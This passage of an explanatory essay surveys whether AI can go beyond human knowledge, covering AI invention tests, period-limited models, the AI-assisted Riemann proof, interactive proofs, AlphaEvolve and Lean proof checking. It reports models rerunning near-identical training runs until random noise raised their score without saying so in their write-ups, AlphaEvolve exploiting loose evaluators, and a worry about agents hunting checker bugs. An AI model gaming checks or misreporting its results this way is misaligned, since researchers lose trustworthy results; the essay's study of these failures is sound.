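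*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disagrees with Yue and colleagues and proposes a curriculum, meaning a planned order of tasks. A curriculum can give the learner tasks at which it sometimes succeeds, as evenly matched opponents do in self-play. A model that first learns from easier problems may start to solve a hard one occasionally, and reinforcement learning can then make those successes more frequent.

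AlphaZero, which had no pretraining, shows that human data need not limit what an AI can learn, but it does not settle whether human data limits language models. One difference is that AlphaZero's network could learn from the better moves its search found, while a language model that learns only from its own unaided attempts has no such source of better examples.

### Asking models to invent something

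A more direct approach is to test whether a model can come up with an invention that people have already made but the model hasn't seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by Epoch AI. The invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optization (SDPO), a training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, whose training data didn't include SDPO, to develop a training method that beat a strong existing one. Each model could use 3,000 hours of GPU time for experiments but had no internet access.

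Neither model's method came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the improvement that SDPO gives. It also made training much slower, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for that. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method didn't help at all. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and neither write-up made this clear.

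The 15% can't be attributed to a ceiling on ideas alone, because the test evidently measures the ability to carry out research as well as the ability to invent. Newer models, which had apparently memorised the SDPO paper, still didn't fully match its results. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. The test also covers only one invention, and models have improved quickly.

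Other evidence from AI research supports the same conclusion. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* calls the poor performance of leading systems on such work an unresolved bottleneck. These systems can do better than people when the goal is precise, though not necessarily by having new ideas. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* gives the example of TTT-Discover, an AI method that sped up a small program used in the protein-structure system AlphaFold, beating the best human version by more than 15%. The engineers who had set the task judged its strategy to be like that of the best humans, "but executed better". For comparison, the same article counts Muon, a new way of adjusting a network's parameters that people came up with in 2024, as a deep contribution. Muon cut the training time in a public speed contest by 21%.

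### Models from before 1931

People have begun to try Silver and Sutton's thought experiment about systems trained on the ideas of past centuries. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a language model on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, describes several such attempts.

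The independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on data from before 1900. Hla told it about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, and about the lift thought experiment that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it didn't develop the suggestion. It mostly failed, imitating the phrasing of old texts without grasping how the phenomena were related.

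Levine and colleagues tested whether talkie, the model trained on pre-1931 text, could write programs in Python, a modern programming language. They showed it example programs and gave it 100 attempts at each new problem. Its only correct solutions were one-line programs and small changes to the examples. In one case, the prompt contained a function that shifts every letter five places forward in the alphabet, and talkie changed a plus sign to a minus sign to produce the function that reverses the shift. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but a model could also make a one-character change by chance in 100 attempts.

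Later text is hard to keep out of these models' training data, because a modern edition of an old book may have a new introduction and libraries sometimes record the wrong date. Talkie, for example, can give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests for such leaks with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. If a model can describe an event from after its cutoff, its training data probably included later text. Leaks could make a model appear to succeed when it hasn't, but they can't explain the failures.

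The failures are also weak evidence because Talkie is small. It has 13 billion parameters, and Levine and colleagues were still working towards a model at the level of GPT-3, which came out in 2020. If a model of that size can't reinvent relativity, we can't infer much about whether a much larger one with the same cutoff could. A clear success would be far more informative than these failures.

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects larger models to fail as well. The paper distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction works out what follows from given premises, induction finds a general rule in many observations, and abduction (which has a narrower meaning in *Absolute Zero*) proposes a new explanation. Einstein had too few measurements to reach general relativity by induction, and he couldn't deduce its axioms because deduction starts from axioms.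 Zahavy concludes that Einstein needed an abductive "jump", and that language models are "structurally incapable" of making one.

The history may well be right, but "structurally incapable" is a strong conclusion to draw from it. A system could propose many candidate axioms, deduce the consequences of each and discard those that conflict with the few measurements available. It might make a great many bad guesses, but it would need no ability beyond guessing, deduction and testing. Experiments like Hla's, rather than arguments about structure, could show whether it would ever guess right.

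An experiment by the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues suggests that human text isn't the only obstacle. 张 reports that they gave a model many simulated solar systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the motions, but it came up with a different, wrong law for each system. It was learning from the planets' motions, so human opinions about gravity weren't holding it back. Replacing human data with measurements therefore doesn't guarantee that a system will find the principle behind them.

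### The fields behind the Riemann proof

The Riemann Hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved in late 2026, had looked like a problem where human data might set a ceiling. In March of that year, the mathematician Terence Tao said that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics, or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. In October, five weeks before the proof, he said that AI still couldn't make progress on it, and suggested that people and AI together might do so around 2050. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can tell so far.

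Tony Zador, a neuroscientist, had heard mathematicians say that proofs found with AI range over more areas than human proofs do, and he made a map to test this. He grouped about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields of mathematics. Then he had a program assign each file in five Lean proofs to a field, based on the file's name and the names of the results in it. Two of the proofs came from AI: the Riemann proof, and OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under an outside force. The other three were human proofs, including Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

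The Riemann proof ranked first on both of Zador's measures. It covered 12 fields, in a count that gives less weight to fields with only a few steps. In 29% of the cases where one step used another, the two steps came from different fields.

These numbers fit what the mathematicians said, but they are rough. Zador points out that he is not a mathematician and that the sorting was automatic. There are only five proofs, each of a different theorem. The Riemann Hypothesis might need many fields no matter who proves it, and there is no human proof to compare with. The file names also partly reflect how somebody chose to organise the Lean version.

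Zador compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching more sequences of moves than any person could. Every theorem follows from the axioms, so finding a proof is a search through possible arguments, and only an AI has read enough to search all of mathematics at once. The comparison leaves out how Claude narrowed the search. The number of possible arguments grows so fast with their length that nobody could try them all, so Claude must have had a good sense of which steps were promising. It presumably got much of that sense from human mathematics and some from reinforcement learning.

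Whether this counts as going beyond the data depends on whose knowledge sets the limit. No mathematician has mastered all the fields the proof uses and everything else Claude has read, so the combination may well have been beyond any one person, but the ingredients seem to have been in the literature. Mullainathan had a similar view of an earlier case, in which AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős in May 2026. According to 张, he called the refutation a real conceptual advance that introduced some small new abstractions, but thought it drew together ideas mathematicians already had.

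It would be wrong to dismiss this as mere recombination, because one of Tao's two conditions was a new connection between known areas, and people value such connections highly when other people find them. Zador's map doesn't show whether the proof contains one, because it counts links between fields whether or not they are new. But the proof is a serious problem for the claim that a system built on human data can't go beyond what people know. That claim could survive only if reinforcement learning deserved all the credit for the difference.

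Silver and Sutton's argument is stronger for the natural sciences than for mathematics. A theorem follows from axioms that are already written down, so a good enough search can find it. But no combination of the books available in 1850 would have revealed the photoelectric effect, which Heinrich Hertz came across in 1887 while experimenting with sparks.

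## Why checking an answer can be easier than finding it

A search for proofs or molecules is useful only if somebody can recognise a good result. Recognising one often takes far less work than finding it. For example, suppose you want to find two smaller whole numbers that multiply to give 8,051. If you divide by each prime in turn, you fail 22 times, from 2 up to 79, before 83 works. Somebody given the answer, 83 × 97, can confirm it with one multiplication.

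The gap between the work of finding a number's factors and the work of checking them grows with the size of the number. If a number is the product of two 300-digit primes, finding them by trying the primes in turn would take more than 10²⁹⁰ divisions, but a laptop can check the answer by multiplying the two factors in a fraction of a second.

Some of the difficulty depends on the method, though. The number 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², and *a*² − *b*² always equals (*a* − *b*)(*a* + *b*), which immediately gives 83 × 97. A problem can look hard only because nobody has noticed a trick, so it is risky to assume that finding the answer will always be hard.

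### Certificates

A *certificate* is a piece of information that lets a program confirm an answer quickly. "Quickly" here means in *polynomial time*, where the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of the input, such as its square or cube. The class *NP* contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, and for which nothing passes the check when the answer is "no". One such question is "Does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 90?", and 83 is a certificate for it. The class *P* contains the yes-or-no questions that a program can answer in polynomial time without a certificate.

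The standard example of an NP question is 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions on *n* true-or-false variables, and each condition names up to three of them, as in "*a* is true, or *b* is false, or *c* is true". The question is whether some choice of values meets every condition. Such a choice is a certificate, because a program can check it against each condition in turn. Finding one by trial and error can take far longer, since 100 variables allow about 10³⁰ choices.

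3-SAT is also as hard as any problem in NP, meaning that a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every other NP problem. One such problem is deciding whether a formal statement has a proof of at most a given length. If the method were also fast in practice, a computer could find any proof of reasonable length about as routinely as it now checks one.

Nobody knows whether such a method exists. This question is called the P versus NP problem. Most computer scientists expect that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved that even one NP question takes longer than polynomial time.

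For years researchers also worked with a stronger guess, the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*. It holds that every method for 3-SAT needs at least *c*ⁿ steps on the hardest inputs with *n* variables, for some constant *c* greater than 1. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) wrote on their blog, *Computational Complexity*. Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of the new 3-SAT method, which an OpenAI model found, as roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*). That eventually falls below *c*ⁿ for any *c* greater than 1, because √log *n* grows without limit. But √log *n* grows so slowly that it is only about 4 at a million variables, where the method would need a number of steps about 100,000 digits long.

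The method is therefore useless in practice, and it is much too slow to settle P versus NP. But researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, and those arguments no longer hold. The other problems may still be hard, but the main evidence for the hypothesis was that nobody had found a better method, and an AI system has now found one.

### Questioning a prover that nobody trusts

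A certificate is a single message that the checker reads and accepts or rejects. A checker that can also ask questions may be able to confirm much more. In an *interactive proof*, a weak checker that can make random choices exchanges messages with a prover that may have unlimited computing power and may be lying. An honest prover must be able to convince the checker of a true claim, while no prover, whatever its strategy, can have more than a small probability of convincing it of a false one.

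The *sum-check protocol* does this for sums that have too many terms for the checker to add up. Take the function

*g*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + 2*xy*

where *x* and *y* can each be 0 or 1. Its four values are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the sum is 4. Anyone can add four numbers, but with 50 variables there would be about 10¹⁵ of them. So imagine that the checker can't add up the terms and can only work out *g* at a single point. Both sides calculate modulo 101, which means that they keep only the remainder after dividing by 101. An honest run looks like this:

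1. The prover claims that the sum is 4. It adds up the terms over *y* only, leaving *x* as a variable *X*, and sends the result: *g*(*X*, 0) + *g*(*X*, 1) = *X* + 3*X* = 4*X*.
2. The checker puts in 0 and 1 and adds: 0 + 4 = 4, as claimed. It then picks a random value for *x*, say 5, at which 4*X* is 20. The prover now has to show that *g*(5, 0) + *g*(5, 1) = 20.
3. The prover sends *g*(5, *Y*), which is 5 + 10*Y*.
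4. The checker again puts in 0 and 1 and adds: 5 + 15 = 20, as claimed. It picks a random value for *y*, say 7, at which 5 + 10*Y* is 75.
5. The checker works out *g*(5, 7) for itself. It is 5 + 2 × 5 × 7 = 75, so the checker accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 5. It can't send 4*X*, because 0 + 4 is not 5, so it has to send a false polynomial. It might choose 1 + 3*X*, which passes the test because 1 + 4 = 5. The checker again picks *X* = 5 and gets 16. The true value is 20, so the prover has to defend a new false claim, that *g*(5, 0) + *g*(5, 1) = 16. It sends 5 + 6*Y*, which passes because 5 + 11 = 16. The checker picks *Y* = 7 and gets 47, works out that *g*(5, 7) is 75, and rejects the claim.

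The lie could have gone undetected only by luck. The checker rejects anything that isn't a straight line, and two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false line agrees with the true one at no more than one of the 101 possible values. Here 1 + 3*X* agrees with 4*X* only at *X* = 1, and 5 + 6*Y* agrees with 5 + 10*Y* only at *Y* = 0. Over two rounds, a lying prover goes undetected with a probability of at most 2/101, about 2%. Replacing 101 with a much larger prime makes that probability negligible.

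The prover must not know the random choices in advance. If it knew that the checker would pick 5, it could send 23 + 60*X*. This passes the first test because its values at *X* = 0 and *X* = 1 are 23 and 83, which add up to 106 and leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 101. At *X* = 5 it gives 323, which leaves a remainder of 20, the true value. The prover could then answer honestly for the rest of the run, and the checker would accept a false sum.

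With 50 variables, the checker needs 50 short rounds and a single evaluation of *g*. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow (of the blog), Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised the protocol around 1990, and Adi Shamir soon built on it to prove a theorem with a very short statement:

IP = PSPACE

IP is the class of questions that have interactive proofs with a polynomial-time checker. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP, and also questions for which nobody knows a short certificate, such as whether a 3-SAT problem has no solution, or whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a reasonable limit on its length.

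The theorem doesn't assume that the prover is honest, but it does require a question with a precise formal statement and an answer that follows from the input alone. The checker must be able to work out the last value, like *g*(5, 7), without help. The prover must be powerful enough to compute the honest answers, and for hard PSPACE questions every known method can take longer than the age of the universe. Proposals for debate between AI systems aim to extend the idea to questions that people have to judge, where these conditions don't obviously hold.

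### Proposing programs and keeping the best

An unreliable source of suggestions can be useful if the suggestions are easy to check. If 999 out of 1,000 are worthless but a program can reject them, the remaining one may be a discovery.

Google DeepMind's FunSearch was one of the first systems to get results on open problems in this way with a language model. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), it evolved programs that construct large "cap sets", collections of points in a special kind of grid with no three in a line, and it beat the best known bounds. It also found better rules of thumb for packing items into bins.

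FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a language model. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can evolve files of hundreds of lines and gets by with thousands of samples. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop:

1. A person writes an evaluator, which is a program that scores any proposed solution, and a starting program, which can be crude.
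2. AlphaEvolve picks a program from its database to improve, along with a few others as inspiration.
3. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, with any background the person has supplied.
4. A language model replies with edits, each giving a piece of code to find and the code to put in its place.
5. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the evaluator on the new program. It can start with easy tests, so that bad programs drop out early.
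6. It stores promising programs with their scores, and the loop starts again.

The database also keeps a variety of programs, because editing the best one so far may not lead to a better one. Unlike AlphaZero's network, which got better with practice, the language model keeps the same parameters while the collection of programs it edits improves.

For mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve usually evolves programs that search for an answer instead of programs that output one directly. Each search program gets a fixed time, such as 100 or 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. A call to a language model is slow and takes a lot of computation, but one call can produce a search program that then tries millions of candidates, using little computation for each.

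### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The usual way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices takes 8 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with 7. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers as well as ordinary ones.

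Saving one multiplication matters because the method can be applied to blocks within blocks. *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2026) gives the general rule: if a method multiplies *k* × *k* matrices with *r* multiplications, then the time for large *N* × *N* matrices grows as *N* to the power log*ₖ* *r*. The power is about 2.807 for 49 multiplications and 2.792 for 48. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, that means about 12% fewer multiplications. (The saving in time could be smaller, since the method also involves additions.)

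The result comes with everything needed to check it. Each of the 48 steps multiplies a weighted sum of entries from one matrix by a weighted sum of entries from the other, and each entry of the answer is a weighted sum of the 48 products. A program checks the method by expanding these expressions and comparing 4,096 coefficients with their correct values, of which 64 are 1 and the rest are 0. The search uses approximate decimals, which could hide a small error, so the evaluator rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of 0.5 before checking that the equations hold exactly.

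Finding the weights was much harder. AlphaEvolve started from a standard optimisation program and changed it extensively over 15 rounds of edits, and the improved program found the weights. AlphaEvolve also beat the previous records for 13 other sizes of matrix.

A month later, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) presented an equivalent method that uses only fractions and whole numbers, so complex numbers are unnecessary. The method comes from transforming AlphaEvolve's in a way that can't change the number of multiplications. The same paper notes that an earlier publication had announced a similar result, which casts some doubt on Novikov and colleagues' claim that AlphaEvolve was first. For arithmetic with only 0 and 1, an older AI system had already found a method that needs only 47 multiplications.

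### Sixty-seven problems

A single record could depend largely on which problem was chosen. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports AlphaEvolve's results on 67 problems, including its failures. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several.

One problem is to find the largest number of points you can choose on a 64 × 64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. The record was 110. The researchers who set it suspected that 112 was possible but spent many months looking for an example without finding one. AlphaEvolve found one in a few days, after the team told it that the best arrangements were probably nearly symmetrical, with most points near the edge. Anyone can confirm that the example works by having a computer check all 227,920 sets of three points.

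Advice generally helped AlphaEvolve a lot, even when it didn't say how to solve the problem. In one experiment, the team told the system only that a construction of a certain size was possible, and it immediately began to find much better ones than before. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at finding things within reach of current mathematics that nobody had taken the time to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new ideas. They were judging one system in 2025, a year before the Riemann proof.

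### When the checker is loose

The search optimizes for whatever the evaluator measures, even where the evaluator is wrong. Georgiev and colleagues call this a "cheating phenomenon". It is a form of specification gaming, which also occurs in trained agents.

The clearest case involved networks of points joined by lines. A network with a large enough share of all possible connections must contain some triangles, and mathematicians already knew the smallest possible share of triangles for each share of connections. On a graph, these minimums form a curve made of arches. The team tested whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover this curve using 100 example networks, each of which gave one point on the graph. The evaluator joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, and a smaller area scored better. But a straight line between the two feet of an arch passes below the arch.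 AlphaEvolve spaced its points to cut off as much area as possible, so the measured area was smaller than the area under the true curve, which should have been the best possible score.

The team fixed this by replacing the straight lines with ones that provably never pass below the true curve, and the search then converged on the right answer. They had noticed the error because they already knew the right answer. On an open problem, a slightly loose checker might have accepted a false result that looked like a new record.

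In another case, the evaluator estimated areas under a function numerically. AlphaEvolve eventually proposed a very jagged function for which these estimates were badly wrong, so the function received impossibly high scores. The team says it would now allow only functions made of flat steps of fixed width, which are harder to exploit in this way.

Exact checks are often slow, which makes approximate ones tempting. For a problem about where a function last changes sign, the team compared a fast checker that used rounded decimals with a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. A sensible compromise is to search with a fast checker and recheck the best results with a strict one, as the team did for some polynomials.

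Even an exact score may not support the conclusion people want to draw from it. The team used AlphaEvolve to look for sets of numbers with few different sums and few different products, and it found some that did slightly better than a well-known formula. The counts were right, but on closer inspection the team concluded that the advantage came from the modest size of the sets and would disappear for much larger ones. The result was therefore weak evidence about the general law.

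General claims need a proof. For a problem about sets that contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve proposed a three-dimensional construction that scored well for many prime numbers. Google's Deep Think system then derived a proof covering an infinite family of primes, and AlphaProof translated it into Lean so that a computer could check it. The four-dimensional proof used more advanced mathematics that AlphaProof couldn't handle, so people checked it by hand. According to Google Research's *AI as a research partner*, a proof is acceptable only if a computer confirms it or an expert certifies it.

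It is less clear how much work it takes to write a good evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would steer it towards valid solutions. The difference may reflect the problems, since most of the 67 that Georgiev and colleagues tried already had a number to maximise or minimise. Where no such measure exists, people still have to work out what should count as a solution, however fast the search is.

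### Claims without certificates

Anyone can confirm that a new arrangement of points is better than an old one by checking the arrangement itself. But the claim that *no better arrangement exists* is about every possible arrangement, including those nobody has tried.

The "kissing number" is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous best. A computer can check it by confirming that none of the 175,528 pairs of spheres overlap. But the best proven upper limit is 868, so the kissing number could be between 593 and 868, and the team had no way to use AlphaEvolve to lower that limit. Mathematicians have proved the exact number in some dimensions, including 8 and 24. If 594 spheres don't fit in 11 dimensions, an interactive proof could in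 principle show it, because the question lies in PSPACE, but the prover's computation would be far out of reach with known general methods.

If a long search finds nothing better, that is some evidence that nothing better exists. In one of the 67 problems, AlphaEvolve repeatedly failed to find examples that the team expected to exist. The team realised it had overlooked a condition in the problem and conjectured two new inequalities, which another mathematician later proved. But such evidence can mislead. On 25 October 2026, Fortnow and Gasarch published a post asking when it is plausible that a result is optimal, and three days later they wrote about the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

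The claim that *a plan is safe over decades* also covers a vast number of possibilities, and it can't be stated as precisely as a mathematical claim. If the plan is to bury radioactive waste, no list of rules determines what the ground, the climate and future governments will do, so a checker can't evaluate the claim the way it evaluated *g*(5, 7). Waiting would test the plan, but thirty safe years don't guarantee the next thirty, and a failure would show up only once the harm had begun. A claim that the plan is *unsafe* can be much easier to check. If a survey shows an active fault under the site, a geologist can go and look.

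It is also hard to certify that an explanation is the right one. If you put points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, the most regions you can get inside the circle with one to five points is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. "The number doubles each time" fits all five results, and anyone can check that it does. But with six points, the most you can get is 31, not 32. A different formula gives all six numbers correctly, and a proof shows that it works for any number of points. A scientist trying to explain measurements has no such proof, and a rival explanation may agree with every measurement so far and differ only on one that nobody has made.

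## Proofs that computers have checked and people do not understand

A computer can check a proof written in Lean even if nobody has read it. The best-known case is the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude. On 20 November 2026, he released about 17 million lines of Lean code with no paper explaining them. By the next day, the Lean community had declared the proof correct, though nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end.

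### What the hypothesis states

Prime numbers get rarer as numbers get larger. Near a large number *x*, about one number in every ln *x* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a million, that is about one in 14. Adding up these proportions gives an estimate of the number of primes below *x*. Below a million, the estimate is 78,628 and the true count is 78,498, a difference of 130. If the Riemann Hypothesis is true, the error is never much more than √*x* (1,000 in this case), apart from a factor that grows slowly.

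Riemann put the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function:

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

This sum has a finite value when *s* is greater than 1, and mathematicians extend the function in a standard way to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and also at infinitely many other points. Each of those other zeros adds an error to the estimate of the primes, and that error grows about as fast as *x*^*β*, where *β* is the zero's real part. The hypothesis is that these zeros all have a real part of exactly 1/2, which would keep the total error close to √*x*. A single zero with a real part of 0.9 would eventually produce errors that grow like *x*^0.9.

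Mathematicians had long worked on the assumption that the hypothesis was true. They had proved hundreds of results of the form "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...", as Yates (2026) writes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, and all of those are now theorems. Alpöge's code also proves a generalized version, which is narrower than its name suggests. It covers only the functions that govern primes in evenly spaced sequences, such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on, as Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

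### A proof without a paper

The code has 175,187 files, around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments. Alpöge's accompanying note describes the mathematics only in fragments. The argument derives from Stepanov's method, which relies on polynomials with repeated zeros, such as (*x* − 3)², which has a double zero at 3. Nobody knew what should replace these repeated zeros in a problem about whole numbers. According to Maier, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating them with a long chain of "theta lifts", which carry highly symmetrical functions from one mathematical setting to another. A specialist can probably get some sense of the strategy from this description, but not of why it works.

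The note also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called too unreadable to post. Newspapers and mathematicians took the number seriously. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, said it surprised him more than the proof did. A few days later Alpöge admitted that the length was a joke, and that he had made the document as long as he could because he couldn't produce anything readable anyway. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real figure as 60,000 pages, still far more than anyone would read.

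The announcement of Alpöge's proof, which works but isn't readable, led to the release of a rival proof the same day, a year earlier than planned. Alessandro Masullo had written the rival proof without AI, in 940 pages of readable, ordinary mathematical prose. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. About ninety people and their coding agents then translated it into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, according to McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, and showed that the whole argument rests on a step equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis, so it doesn't prove the hypothesis.

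### How Lean checks a proof

Lean treats a proof as an object and the statement it proves as the object's *type*. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. For example, a library might contain a function *f* that takes proofs that two numbers are odd and returns a proof that their sum is even. If you give *f* proofs that 3 and 5 are odd, it returns a proof that 3 + 5 is even. If you give it a proof that 4 is even, Lean rejects it because the types don't match.

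Only a small part of Lean, the *kernel*, has to check proofs correctly. People and AI systems search for proofs with much larger programs, which may be full of mistakes. Those mistakes don't matter, because the kernel works out the type of whatever the programs produce and compares it with the statement to be proved.

Every proof also starts from axioms, which are assumed without proof. Lean has three standard axioms, and it can list the ones any theorem depends on. The list shows whether an author has added a new axiom or used the keyword "sorry", which lets code compile with part of a proof missing.

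### Four questions about a Lean proof

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published a blog post on how to assess claims that Lean has checked a proof. The post, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), covers whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles and proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug.

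Buzzard illustrates the danger of a wrong statement with Fermat's Last Theorem. A two-line version in Lean might be that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. This looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody can prove a false statement, so a mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is worse. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every prime between 24 and 28 is a perfect square, because there are no primes between 24 and 28.

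Some statements are very long. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote. Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups on the list. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If a definition had described the wrong group, the list would probably have left out a real one, and the system could not have proved the statement because it would have been false.

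The Riemann Hypothesis was a much easier case. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already published a formal statement of it as part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts in number theory had gone over it. It says that if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. (It excludes 1 because the zeta function is infinite there, while Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.)

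There is a second reason to believe that the statement is right. Combined with an existing formal proof, Alpöge's theorem yields Robin's inequality, which mathematicians know to be equivalent to the hypothesis. For every whole number *n* above 5,040,

*σ*(*n*) < *e*^*γ* · *n* · ln ln *n*

where *σ*(*n*) is the sum of the numbers that divide *n*, and *e*^*γ* is about 1.781. For *n* = 10,080 the left side is 39,312 and the right side is about 39,877. The inequality doesn't mention the zeta function, so a reader can understand this consequence without trusting Mathlib's definition of it.

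Compiling the code mostly requires a big enough computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. He also ran the code in a sandbox, sealed off from the rest of the machine, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. According to the Lean community blog, dozens of people compiled the code for the Riemann proof and got the same raw proof file.

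Code that compiles may not prove the theorem it appears to prove. An author could redefine a symbol somewhere in 17 million lines, so that the last line reads like the Riemann Hypothesis but means something trivial. Volunteers therefore wrote a separate file that contains Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis and none of Alpöge's code. Two comparison programs confirmed that his theorem has the same statement.

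The omission can also be easy to see in the code. About 290 of the papers that OpenAI released in October came with Lean code, but for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who saw "with Lean code" could easily have assumed it.

### Bugs, and checkers with proofs of their own

Bugs in the kernel are rare, but in July 2026 one led to a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, you will eventually reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains what went wrong in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Parts of certain definitions disappeared during processing before the kernel had checked their types. An invalid expression in those parts could lead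 the kernel to accept a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. Lean's developers produced a fix an hour after the report.

An older version of nanoda, a separate checker written in another language, accepted the same false proof because of an unrelated bug that its developer had already fixed. A second checker still helps, since the false proof needed two different bugs to get past both. But the checkers aren't all independent. Another one, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because that part of its design was copied from the kernel.

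Adding more checkers makes an undetected bug less likely, but a proof about the checker itself can rule out whole kinds of bug. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the development of con-leche, a checker with such a proof. Claude wrote both the program and its proof under Breitner's supervision. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), the proof shows that anything con-leche accepts can be reinterpreted as a collection of true statements about sets. If set theory is consistent, a contradiction can't be true of sets, so con-leche can't accept one.

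The proof covers con-leche's algorithm but not the software that turns it into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a second language, Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. An error in the underlying software would now go unnoticed only if it occurred in both languages. Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so in principle that proof might still be faulty if the kernel had the wrong kind of bug. Claude worked on both con-leche and the Riemann proof, so it is reassuring that checkers written by other people also accepted the Riemann proof.

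Some people worry that an AI system might look for a bug in Lean instead of a proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. For the Riemann proof, the volunteers also ran their checkers on the raw proof file, which contains no code that could interfere with the checking.

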